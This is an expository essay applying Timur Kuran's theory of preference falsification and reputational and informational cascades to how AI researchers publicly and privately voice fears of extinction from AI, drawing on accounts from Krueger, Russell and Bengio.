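# Preference falsification and reputational cascades among AI researchers about extinction risk

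## What is preference falsification?

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of how other people will react. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while he heard the same people "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If he was right, outsiders who rely on public statements underestimate how much the people building advanced AI worry that it could kill everyone.

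Kuran coined the term in a 1987 article, where he argued that widely disliked policies may appear popular when people misstate their views on them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) used the idea to explain political surprises such as the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, which almost nobody foresaw. Sixteen months earlier, a CIA study had found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak, so the government seems solid, even to its enemies, until a small shock brings the dislike into the open. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applied the same reasoning to communism in Eastern Europe, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States. The theory applies wherever people care what colleagues and neighbours think of them, even where there is no secret police.

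### The sum behind a public statement

Kuran treats a public statement as a choice with three payoffs. A person whose private view is x, and who is considering saying y, adds up:

V(y) = I(y) + R(y) + E(y, x)

I is what Kuran calls intrinsic utility, the value to the speaker of the outcome the statement helps bring about. R is reputational utility, what the speaker gains or loses through other people's reactions. E is expressive utility, the satisfaction of speaking one's mind or the discomfort of not doing so. The person says whichever y has the highest total utility, and falsifies when R makes that y differ from x. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives a simple example in which a person wants 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, would feel most honest saying 30, and would please everybody else by saying 70. Unless one consideration far outweighs the others,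 the person says something in between.

The intrinsic part, what a person gains from the outcome itself, is often left out. Kuran's 1989 model omits it because one citizen's voice hardly affects who governs, so citizens take the outcome as given and weigh only reputation and integrity. That assumption seems reasonable for a junior engineer at a large AI company but is less reasonable for a chief executive or a famous scientist. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups know their words may decide the matter, and may exaggerate or hide how extreme their views are to influence the result. A researcher who overstated her estimate of the risk to push a senator into acting would be misstating her view strategically, which falls outside preference falsification.

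Conformity pressure acts through reputation, the social or professional reward for voicing the expected view or the penalty for failing to. Rasmusen complained that Kuran never explained why people should care what opinions others hold. *Acceptable Discourse* later offered one answer, a formal model in which opinions matter to listeners as signals of the speaker's values. On that reading, a researcher who gives a high estimate of the danger from AI might seem conscientious in one laboratory and gullible in another, so reputation can push stated estimates up or down.

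Kuran's evidence for the expressive part is that some of the Shah's supporters stuck with him at great peril even after he had fallen. People who cared only about reputation would all have switched sides once that was rewarded. In the model, the discomfort grows with the distance between x and y, so people with the strongest private views are the hardest to silence. If that holds for AI researchers, then, other things equal, the first to speak openly about extinction will be the ones who fear it most, and their views will be a poor guide to what their quiet colleagues think. Rasmusen doubted this part of the theory too. He wrote that many people have no wish to express themselves, and that some of those who do mainly want to stand out, which could lead them to call for 100 when everyone around them privately favours 30.

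To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent. Nothing this researcher says alone will change what anybody builds, so the intrinsic part is zero.

| What she could say | Reputation | Speaking her mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I put it at about 20 percent" | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| "There are long-term risks worth studying" | 0 | −2 | −2 |
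| "Extinction talk is science fiction" | +1 | −5 | −4 |

She picks the vague sentence. Now suppose several respected colleagues give their own figures, and the penalty for frankness shrinks from 6 to 1. Frankness now has a total payoff of −1, the best of the three options, so she says 20 percent, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

A second researcher privately puts the risk at 1 percent and works in a group that admires alarm. Saying 20 percent adds 6 for esteem and subtracts 5 for discomfort, for a total of +1. Honestly saying "about 1 percent" subtracts 1 for esteem and nothing for discomfort, for a total of −1. So he also says 20 percent, and a journalist who interviewed both researchers would record the same estimate from each.

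### Beliefs, wishes and near misses

Kuran's word "preference" suggests something a person wants, but much of the argument over AI is about what people believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), a study of public scares about health and safety, distinguishes preference falsification from knowledge falsification. One of its main cases is Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood beside a chemical waste dump. An official there who endorsed an alarming report, despite knowing of data that made it suspect, would be committing knowledge falsification. If he also pretended to approve of a plan to relocate the residents that he thought ludicrous, he would be committing preference falsification.

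An AI researcher who says "I think this could kill everyone" is stating a belief, while "I want this slowed" states a preference. She can be honest about one and misstate the other. She may also sincerely hold the belief without the preference, for instance because she expects a less careful rival to take the lead if her company slows down. In his review in The New Republic, Sunstein uses "preference falsification" for misstated beliefs as well, and this broader use is more convenient for AI because the disputed statements are so often about beliefs. The term is not an accusation. Kuran and Sunstein point out that falsification sometimes does good, as when an ignorant person goes along with a room full of trained professionals.

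Preference falsification comes in degrees. At the extreme, a person asserts the opposite of what she thinks. Milder forms include keeping quiet about doubts over a report, or passing off intense fear as mild concern, or the reverse. People may also falsify their preferences in response to pressure they only anticipate. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who considers a waste spill harmless but shades her remarks in case the public later decides that it was dangerous, which they call "reputational insurance". An AI researcher could do the same by voicing a little worry now, or none, depending on which view she expects to prevail.

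The milder forms of preference falsification are hard to separate from behavior that isn't falsification. Silence withholds a view without putting a false one in its place, though colleagues may well mistake it for agreement. Diplomatic wording is harder to classify, and the useful test is what a reasonable listener ends up believing about the speaker. A researcher who says "I'm quite concerned" instead of "I'm terrified" is being polite if the listener still understands that she is seriously afraid, but she is falsifying if she chose the phrase to keep him from understanding that. Coxon's complaint about phrasing is a borderline case, and his post alone doesn't show whether his colleagues were being polite or falsifying their views.

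Stating a company's official line also differs from preference falsification, because the audience knows the view is the company's. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, quotes Anthropic's recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A spokesperson who repeats that sentence neither reveals her own view nor claims to, but an employee who presents it under his own name as his personal conviction, while privately doubting it, is falsifying his preference.

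In his book, Kuran defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In the 1989 paper, he defines it as the position the person would take in a secret ballot. Sunstein thought this contrast between private and public preferences was too simple. He argued that people form even their most private opinions from what others say in public, and that their own public statements sometimes express the view they would endorse on reflection.

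The theory survives his objection, because one can still ask what a person would say if nobody could hold it against them. But testimony like Coxon's needs careful reading, since even a private remark to a colleague over lunch has an audience. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of her sceptical advisers and then plays it up for reporters, and is insincere both times. Similarly, if a company's staff expect one another to be frightened, some may express more fear to colleagues than they feel.

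### What the members of a group know about each other

Explaining the theory also requires terms for what people know about one another. In a research group of ten that meets every week, for example, eight members might privately fear that AI could cause extinction, while each assumes that the other nine find the idea silly.

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as each member's guess about the other nine. Pluralistic ignorance is when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. This group is an example, because eight of its members are worried and each feels alone in worrying.

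Suppose the group's leader discovers the true count and emails it to each member separately. Everyone now knows that eight of the ten are worried, but no member can tell whether the others got the email, so anyone thinking of speaking up still can't count on others to join them. If the leader instead reads the number aloud at the weekly meeting, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. The count is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The difference matters because R depends on how a speaker expects others to react, and their reactions depend on what they think everybody else accepts. Many leading AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, and its preamble uses the term in this sense. The organisation wrote there that it can be difficult to voice concerns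 about the most severe risks, and that it meant the statement "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously.

Views can also spread from person to person in a chain, and Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two kinds of cascade. In an informational cascade, people treat others' statements as evidence of what is true. For example, a newcomer who has never studied extinction risk might start to fear it because three senior colleagues do, and they have presumably looked into it. In a reputational cascade, people join in because they worry about what others will think of them if they don't. A newcomer with the same three colleagues might voice fear without changing his private view, because doubters in this group look careless.

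A view that spreads through either kind of cascade may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns that set off cascades have often alerted the public to neglected problems. They also warn that an informational cascade can leave a whole group sharing a judgment based on very little information, and that a small shock may then overturn that judgment. They consider purely informational cascades rare. The two kinds usually reinforce each other, because people treat what others say for approval as evidence, and years of insincere talk can change what people sincerely think. How far either kind of cascade spreads depends on each person's threshold, which is the number of others who must have spoken before that person will.

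### Extinction risk and p(doom)

In this debate, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Some surveys widen the question to include permanent loss of human control, which a person could think far more likely. Researchers informally call their own estimate p(doom), where "p" stands for probability and "doom" usually also includes catastrophes comparable to extinction.

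This looseness makes people's statements hard to compare. Among the Anthropic researchers who publicly agreed with Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Axios reported. His colleague Samuel Marks spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and gave no number. Signatories of the 2023 statement called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both honestly sign that. Two researchers may therefore appear to disagree, or one may appear to have changed her mind between an interview and a survey, only because the questions were different.

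### Hidden worry or rewarded worry

Many more AI researchers have spoken publicly about extinction since 2023, and there are two competing hypotheses about why. The first is that researchers were already worried but kept quiet because speaking up could hurt their reputations, and the signed statements reduced that risk. The Center for AI Safety itself explains the change this way, and the first researcher in the table fits this explanation. The second hypothesis is that the statements created a new reward for sounding worried, so people with mild fears or none, like her colleague at 1 percent, began to voice concern.

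Critics of the AI companies hold a commercial version of the second hypothesis. Huamani reports that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and Axios adds the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". But this motive belongs more to a company than to its researchers, and an employee could sincerely fear a danger that his employer profits from advertising.

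The hypotheses predict different anonymous answers. If the statements led researchers to voice worry they had been hiding, anonymous surveys before 2023 should have found considerable worry, and more than the same people expressed in public. If the statements made worry socially rewarding, researchers should now express more worry in public than anonymously, and more to audiences that admire it. Researchers may also have sincerely changed their minds as they watched AI systems improve, in which case public and anonymous worry should have risen together.

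Recollections are weaker evidence than they look. Kuran observed that after a revolution, people who had been content under the old regime find it useful to claim that they had always opposed it. A researcher who says today that he was secretly afraid in 2020 may be telling the truth, but saying so now is much less risky to his reputation and may even improve it.

Both hypotheses can be true, each of different people. The field includes professors, students, engineers and executives, who answer to different audiences. After the same statement, some may have felt free to say what they already believed, while others may have learned what they were expected to say.

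## How can one voice bring out many others?

Voicing worry usually does less damage to a researcher's reputation as more people speak, because colleagues find it harder to laugh at the fifth person who says something than at the first. A worried researcher speaks once enough others have spoken that this damage is smaller than the discomfort of keeping quiet. The number of earlier speakers she needs is her threshold, which Kuran called a "revolutionary threshold" in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. It is the point where, in a phrase that *Introduction to Activism* quotes, the external cost of joining the opposition "falls below his internal cost of preference falsification".

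Kuran's 1989 paper expresses the same idea in algebra. People choose to support either the government or the opposition, and the reputational benefit of choosing a side grows with the share of people already on it. The more strongly a person privately favours the opposition, the smaller it can look and still get him to join.

### Ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers all privately fear extinction from AI. A researcher who speaks up loses 10 points of reputation if no colleague has spoken yet, and one point less for each colleague who has. Staying silent causes the most worried researcher 10 points of discomfort, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Each researcher speaks once the loss of reputation is no greater than the discomfort of silence. Their thresholds, meaning the number of colleagues who must speak before they will, are therefore 0 for the most worried, 1 for the next, and so on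 up to 9.

The most worried researcher speaks at once. That lowers the penalty for speaking to 9 for everyone else, which is low enough for the second most worried researcher to speak. The penalty then falls to 8, and the third joins in. The chain continues until all ten have spoken.

If the second researcher instead has a manager who dislikes this kind of talk, her penalty for speaking is one point higher than the others', and her threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first researcher still speaks, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows. A journalist would hear alarm from all ten researchers in the first version of the group and from one apparent eccentric in the second, although each researcher's beliefs are the same in both.

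In the second version, if a scientist from outside the group speaks up, the count reaches two, both researchers with a threshold of 2 join, and the rest soon follow. Once all ten are speaking, none has a reason to stop, since each can see nine others. The same group can therefore settle at one voice or at ten. Kuran also lets some voices count for more than others, as a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. If the first researcher were famous enough to count as two voices, she could restart the chain without an outsider.

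Kuran proposed a measure of how ready a group is for such a shift. It is the size of the shift that could happen, minus the push needed to start it, divided by the largest shift imaginable. The stalled group could go from 10 percent speaking to 100 percent, a shift of 0.9, and needs a push of 0.1, so it scores 0.8 out of 1. In another group of ten, one worried researcher has also spoken, but the other nine think the fear is nonsense and would never voice it, so that group scores zero. An observer who had only the public statements could not tell which group was which.

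In the model, growing private discontent can prepare a shift but cannot start one by itself. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population favours the opposition as strongly as anyone can, yet nobody supports it publicly because nobody is willing to go first. AI researchers' private worry could likewise have grown for years, as the systems improved, while their public statements hardly changed. A cascade can start when people suddenly expect more others to speak, for instance after someone exposes how many have been hiding their views, but only in a group that is ready. A lower penalty for speaking can both prepare a cascade and start one. Kuran notes that the French and Iranian revolutions each followed a loosening of repression.

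### Hard to foresee, easy to explain

Nobody can see other people's thresholds, and even a movement's organisers mostly guess at them. Kuran recounts that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, expected his generation to die before revolution reached Russia, but it broke out within weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, publicly predicted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were looking for another country to take him in when his French visa ran out.

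Afterwards such events look inevitable. Kuran blames two mental shortcuts. Once people know the outcome, they more easily recall facts that fit it, and they expect a great event to have a great cause. Historians of the Iranian revolution therefore point to the fall in oil revenues after 1975, and overlook that Turkey, Brazil and India had severe economic shocks in the same decade without a revolution. Someone explaining a surge of public worry about AI will find plenty of causes, such as a striking new model or an alarming paper, and may forget the earlier models and papers that had no such effect.

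Kuran cites experiments on hindsight bias in which people who had learned how something turned out overestimated what they and others could have predicted. Training reduced the error but didn't remove it. Kuran admired Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution because Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents written before 1789. For AI researchers, the equivalent evidence is what they wrote, or said in anonymous surveys, before the public statements of 2023.

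### Joining for approval and joining for information

The chain among the ten researchers is a reputational cascade, because each researcher who speaks up makes speaking less risky for the others without changing anyone's beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein imagine another cascade, which begins when ambitious journalists and politicians use a waste spill to denounce an industry. The first people to notice join in because they see a chance to look virtuous. As the criticism gets louder, more people notice that the mood has changed and join to protect their own standing. The cascade ends when news of the change has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation.

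This can happen only if people differ in how much they care about reputation or in what they notice. Otherwise they would all move at once at the first hint of pressure. Kuran and Sunstein add a milder motive than fear. Only dissenters have to explain themselves, so a sceptic may go along with the prevailing view simply to be left alone. Some even criticise people they privately agree with, which adds to the pressure on everybody else.

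In an informational cascade, by contrast, people follow one another only because they want to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how they can still reach the wrong conclusion even when everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose some danger from AI is real, but researchers initially think it is as likely as not. Each has examined one piece of evidence, which had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. They announce their verdicts one after another, and each hears the earlier verdicts but doesn't see the evidence behind them.

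The first researcher follows her evidence and is right with probability 2/3. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her verdict, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both are right is therefore 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. The chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

| First two verdicts | Chance | What the third researcher announces |
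|---|---|---|
| Both "real danger" (right) | 5/9 | "Real danger", whatever her own evidence |
| Both "no danger" (wrong) | 2/9 | "No danger", whatever her own evidence |
| One of each | 2/9 | Whatever her own evidence suggests |

Suppose the third researcher has heard "real danger" twice, but her own evidence points the other way. The first verdict makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of danger. The second moves them only to 5 to 2, because it may have come from a coin toss. Her own evidence halves them to 5 to 4. Danger is still more likely, so she announces it despite her evidence. The fourth researcher knows she would have said so regardless, so he learns nothing from her. He faces the same odds she did and says the same, as does everyone after him.

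If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 1 in 1,800. The eventual consensus rests on the evidence of the two researchers who started the cascade, however many others repeat their verdict. It is right 71 percent of the time, barely better than the 67 percent that one researcher would manage alone. If 101 researchers pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

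Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that this makes informational cascades brittle, whereas conformity that people enforce with penalties tends to be rigid. In the example, one public finding against danger, as strong as a single researcher's evidence, could break the run. The odds of danger would drop from 5 to 2 down to 5 to 4, and the next researcher whose own evidence also pointed against danger would put them at 5 to 8 and say so. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts can matter in Kuran's model too, when a group is near its tipping point.

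An anonymous survey would expose a reputational cascade, because people would give different answers once nobody could identify them. It would miss an informational cascade, since the third researcher sincerely thinks that danger is more likely than not. A surveyor would have to ask what evidence she has apart from her colleagues' opinions to detect this. Researchers could correct the error by sharing their evidence, but a one-sentence statement with a list of signatures conveys only their conclusions.

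According to Kuran and Sunstein, an informational cascade can be mistaken only if most people have little reliable information of their own. AI researchers know far more than the public about how the systems work. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and much of the argument concerns systems that don't exist yet, so even a specialist has reason to rely on other people's judgement.

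### Why private conversations are not enough

Both kinds of chain require people to hear one another, and how they hear matters. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people act together by producing common knowledge.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would each sign a letter about extinction risk, but only if sure that the other two would sign as well. They have lunch in pairs, and at each lunch both people admit that they are worried. Everyone now knows that all three are worried. But Ana doesn't know about Ben's lunch with Chloe, so she still hesitates, because Ben might think Chloe is a sceptic and hold back. Ben and Chloe hesitate for the same reason. Even if Ben tells Ana about his lunch with Chloe, Ana can't be sure that Chloe knows he has told her, so Chloe might still hold back. If all three had admitted their worry at the same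 lunch, each would have known that the others had heard everything, and they could all have signed.

Readers of a published list of signatures see who has signed and know that others are seeing the same names. Organisers can collect signatures privately and publish them all on one day, so that nobody has to go first. Some promise to publish nothing until enough people have signed.

Richard Ngo's essay *Power Lies Trembling* (2025) recounts a case from political scientist Naunihal Singh's book on military coups in Ghana. In 1978 essentially all the country's senior officers wanted President Acheampong gone, but they could not find out that they agreed, because meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, and the officers removed the president without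 bloodshed.

Singh also describes how a meeting can mislead the people in it. Plotters have a few confident speakers endorse the coup and then ask whether anyone objects. Nobody dares to, and everyone sees that nobody did, so the coup may go ahead even if nearly everyone in the room was against it. People's behavior becomes common knowledge, but they can draw the wrong conclusion about what the others think. Similarly, if 300 researchers sign an open letter, everyone knows that 300 have signed, but they still have to guess how many of the signers are afraid.

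### Signing without being worried

In the same model, researchers can also come to express worry they don't feel. Suppose all ten worried researchers have signed a statement, and each signature has added one point to the esteem the next signer can expect, so signing is now worth 10 points. Five colleagues think the danger is negligible, and signing would cause them 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5 points of discomfort respectively.

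The first of the five gains 10 and loses 9.5, so he signs. Signing is now worth 11, more than the second one's 10.5 points of discomfort, so she signs too. All five end up on the list, and a third of its fifteen names belong to people who don't believe what it says. If the first had minded one point more, as much as the second, none of the five would have signed. A small difference in one person's discomfort, hard to see from outside, can therefore determine whether a list is honest or padded, just as it can determine whether one person speaks up or ten do.

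Esteem may not grow so steadily in real life, since the five-hundredth signature is unlikely to impress anyone. By then, though, colleagues may have started to notice who hasn't signed. Kuran and Sunstein describe a resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting to a waste dump. At first she finds others who agree with her, then fewer and fewer, until she wonders whether she has missed something obvious. When she gives in, the remaining doubters have one fewer ally. The people who doubt most firmly hold out longest, so a field's few remaining public sceptics may be much more dismissive than those who keep their doubts private.

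A consensus that includes people who only pretend to agree can collapse as suddenly as a silence can break. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments turn on people who helped them to power. Communists, industrialists, clerics and unveiled women all marched against the Shah, though many did not want an Islamic state, and the new rulers had reason to fear that their supporters would desert them as fast as his had. The end of one kind of falsification can also lead straight to another. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as Ngo recounts, Kuran cites a study from the 1970s in which 18 percent of white Americans favoured segregation while 47 percent believed that most white Americans did. That looks like pluralistic ignorance sustaining an unpopular system. Kuran argued that white Americans then began to falsify their views in the opposite direction, and that by 1995 many who opposed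 affirmative action were afraid to say so.

In Kuran's account, revolutionary leaders expose hidden discontent, change people's minds, and make joining more rewarding. The organiser of an open letter may do all three, and would then collect some signatures from people who had been hiding their worry, some from people he had persuaded, and some from people who want to be on the list.

### How far does this apply to AI researchers?

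Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, finds threshold models so useful that he compares them to supply and demand curves in economics. But *Power Lies Trembling* is about coups and political faith, and it mentions advanced AI only once, in passing, in a list of ideas that people help bring about by believing in them. Ngo recommends that people state their true beliefs on controversial subjects more often, because more people may agree with them than it seems, but he doesn't say whether AI researchers have been hiding theirs.

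A reader made the connection in the comments. He argued that people can now put a sizeable probability on extinction from AI without looking crazy, but nobody dares to call for the spending or regulation it would justify, because nobody else is doing so. If he is right, concern for reputation no longer distorts what people say they believe about the risk, but still distorts what they say should be done about it. Another reader offered a simpler explanation, that investors may not believe in the danger, since they put $130 billion into AI in 2024 and could easily have paid for more safety work. Neither reader had data on what anyone privately thought, and both explanations are consistent with inaction.

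Ngo also lists what the simple model leaves out. It allows only two positions, while most people stay noncommittal on most subjects, and it ignores momentum. For AI researchers, the most important omission is that people respond mainly to those around them, whereas the ten people in the example all watch one another. An engineer at a frontier AI company may care about her team's opinion, and a professor about his department's. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can spread through one subgroup without affecting the rest. A single letter might therefore free worried professors in one department to speak and push indifferent engineers at one company to sign.

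### Are thresholds only a story told afterwards?

The main objection to all this is that nobody ever observes a threshold. A theorist concludes that the thresholds formed an unbroken chain if everyone speaks, and that there was a gap if only one person does, so it's hard to see what would prove him wrong. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), part of a series on uprisings, describes the difficulty this way: "One spark sputters; an identical spark starts a prairie fire." Macy and Evtushenko list surprises that researchers have studied with related models, including audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings as well as revolutions. Because the theory fits so many different events after they have happened, it might fit any event.

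Kuran's first reply is that the theory implies revolutions will be surprising. He titled a later article *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), and Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, still hold that revolutions are easy to explain in hindsight and usually impossible to foresee. Taken alone, this reply is weak because a surprising revolution can't count against a theory that predicts surprises.

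A better reply is to measure the other parts of the theory before the event. Kuran ended his 1989 paper by pointing to work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, on tracking private preferences and the pressures that separate them from public ones. Rubin derived that large shocks are more likely to cause a cascade in countries where citizens have more reason to lie about their loyalty, and applied the model to protests that followed austerity measures in developing nations. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation, which required specifying details he had left open. A simulation can show that the theory is internally consistent, but not that it describes any particular group of people.

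This second reply succeeds in part. Nobody is likely to learn AI researchers' thresholds well enough to say which letter or resignation will start a cascade. But a survey can measure whether their anonymous views differ from their public ones, and if there was no gap before 2023, that year's statements could not have led researchers to voice worry they had been hiding. Kuran warns that publishing such a measurement may itself start a cascade.

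### Telling the explanations apart

When more researchers publicly express worry about extinction after a prominent statement, they may be revealing worry they had hidden, responding to new evidence, deferring to the signatories' judgement, or repeating what has become the approved view. Comparing researchers' anonymous answers, public statements and guesses about their colleagues' views can help separate these explanations.

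A match between the number of researchers who are privately worried and the number who say so publicly is weak evidence that people are stating their real views. Suppose 50 researchers in 100 are privately worried, and the number who publicly say they are worried rises from 20 to 50 after a letter. Those 50 could be 35 worried people and 15 unworried ones, with another 15 worried people still silent. Only data that follow the same individuals would reveal this, and anonymous surveys seldom allow it.

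New evidence and deference are also hard to separate, because in both cases people mean what they say. New evidence should change the views of people who have examined it, even if no one signs a letter. Deference should follow the letter and be strongest among people who know least about the subject. People who conform by repeating a view for years may come to believe it, so the table describes the months just before and after an event. It also treats each cause as if it acted alone.

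| If the cause is | Anonymous worry | Public worry | Guesses about colleagues' private worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of hidden worry | High before, about the same after | Well below anonymous worry before, close to it after | Too low before, more accurate after |
| New evidence | Lower before, higher after | Rises about as much as anonymous worry | Roughly accurate before, and rise as colleagues' views change |
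| Informational cascade | Lower before, higher after, mostly among people with little evidence of their own | Rises about as much as anonymous worry | Roughly accurate about conclusions, but people overestimate the independent evidence behind them |
| Conformity | Low before, still low after | Close to anonymous worry before, well above it after | Roughly accurate before, too high after |

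## What kept worried researchers quiet?

The 2023 statements could have released hidden worry only if something had been holding it back. To explain their silence, university researchers mainly cite ridicule, while those at AI companies cite contracts, press officers and the opinion of senior staff. At least one company researcher recalls a fear that he could seldom trace to a particular threat.

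### An embarrassing subject

AI researchers have a history of promising too much. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the field's founders expected machines to match human intelligence within a generation. Progress fell far short, and funders cut their support in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these slumps AI winters.

In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), David Krueger, a machine learning professor with ten years in the field, wrote that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, he wrote, they had narrowed their ambitions to tasks like autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the danger, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

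Fear of AI was awkward to voice partly because anyone who says that superhuman AI might kill everyone is also saying that superhuman AI is possible. To colleagues who remembered the AI winters, that sounded like the old overselling. A listener with no opinion about the danger could still decide that the speaker was naive about the technology.

Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, once had a poor reputation. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a professor who introduced him to neural networks in 2009 and ended the lecture by repeating the conventional wisdom that they didn't work. Three years later, a University of Toronto team used one to win the most competitive image recognition contest. Krueger suspects that the people who had stuck with neural networks, and were finally being proved right, didn't much want to hear that their success might be bad.

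### A worried student in Montreal

Krueger believes he was the second person ever to enter the field largely out of fear of extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. At first Krueger kept his fears to himself because he wasn't sure how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He recalls that they also seemed surprised, as though they had hardly considered the question.

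The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably wipe them out. Bengio played down such fears on Radio Canada. He then sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies, and Bengio wrote 11.

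Krueger reproduces his email, which is better evidence than his memory of how people looked at him. The email shows that a master's student could contradict his supervisor in front of the whole group. His career survived; he did his doctorate under one of Bengio's colleagues and is now a professor at the same university.

Krueger also wrote in the email that the institute's research agenda lacked urgency, which he thought was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". If he was right, even some of the people who spoke publicly about the danger were understating their fear.

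Years later, Krueger gave a darker description to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that extinction was "considered a taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". Yet he had just told the committee that when he arrived in the field, "nobody was really thinking about it". Both remarks could be true, since a taboo can discourage people from taking up a subject, and the few who do may fear for their jobs. But if hardly anyone had thought about extinction, few researchers were hiding worries that a signed statement could bring into the open.

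Krueger's experience around 2016 supports this. According to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety at about that time, and open mockery mostly gave way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on, say, computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they would say not really.

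Krueger mostly found a lack of interest, even in the milder climate. This counts against the idea that many people had been hiding their worry, since some of them should have spoken up. It isn't decisive, because Krueger felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult, so the penalty for agreeing with him had not disappeared.

### What about someone with more standing?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, had the prestige that Krueger lacked. He raised the danger on a conference panel in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Air Mail's *The View from Here* (2026) dates his warnings to the 1990s and adds that "no one much listened".

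In Kuran's model, Russell's opinion might have carried as much weight as several other people's. But Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers, who worked on large neural networks, dismissed him as "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the approaches that came before machine learning). Russell was most respected by people whose own influence was shrinking. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) still presented his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously, but Bengio read the book before publication and carried on with his research as before.

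In *Human Compatible*, Russell was struck by a 2016 report from a Stanford project in which prominent AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. This seemed odd from a field that had been trying to build intelligent machines for sixty years. Russell suspected that his colleagues did not want to face the problem and were uniting against what felt like an attack on AI. They could have had either motive without hiding any fear, because people who defend their field against critics usually believe the defence.

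### Not wanting to believe it

Bengio also describes a reluctance to question his own work, which had little to do with fear of colleagues. He explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but hadn't taken in what it meant for his own career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Taking the argument seriously would have meant asking whether his decades of research had made the world more dangerous. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

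Researchers who hide their worries because they are afraid of colleagues would presumably admit them in an anonymous survey, but those who avoid thinking about the risk have no hidden belief to report. Bengio says he sincerely accepted the usual reassurances that human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that might look nothing like the current ones. If someone had surveyed him anonymously in 2019, he would probably have answered sincerely that he was mildly concerned.

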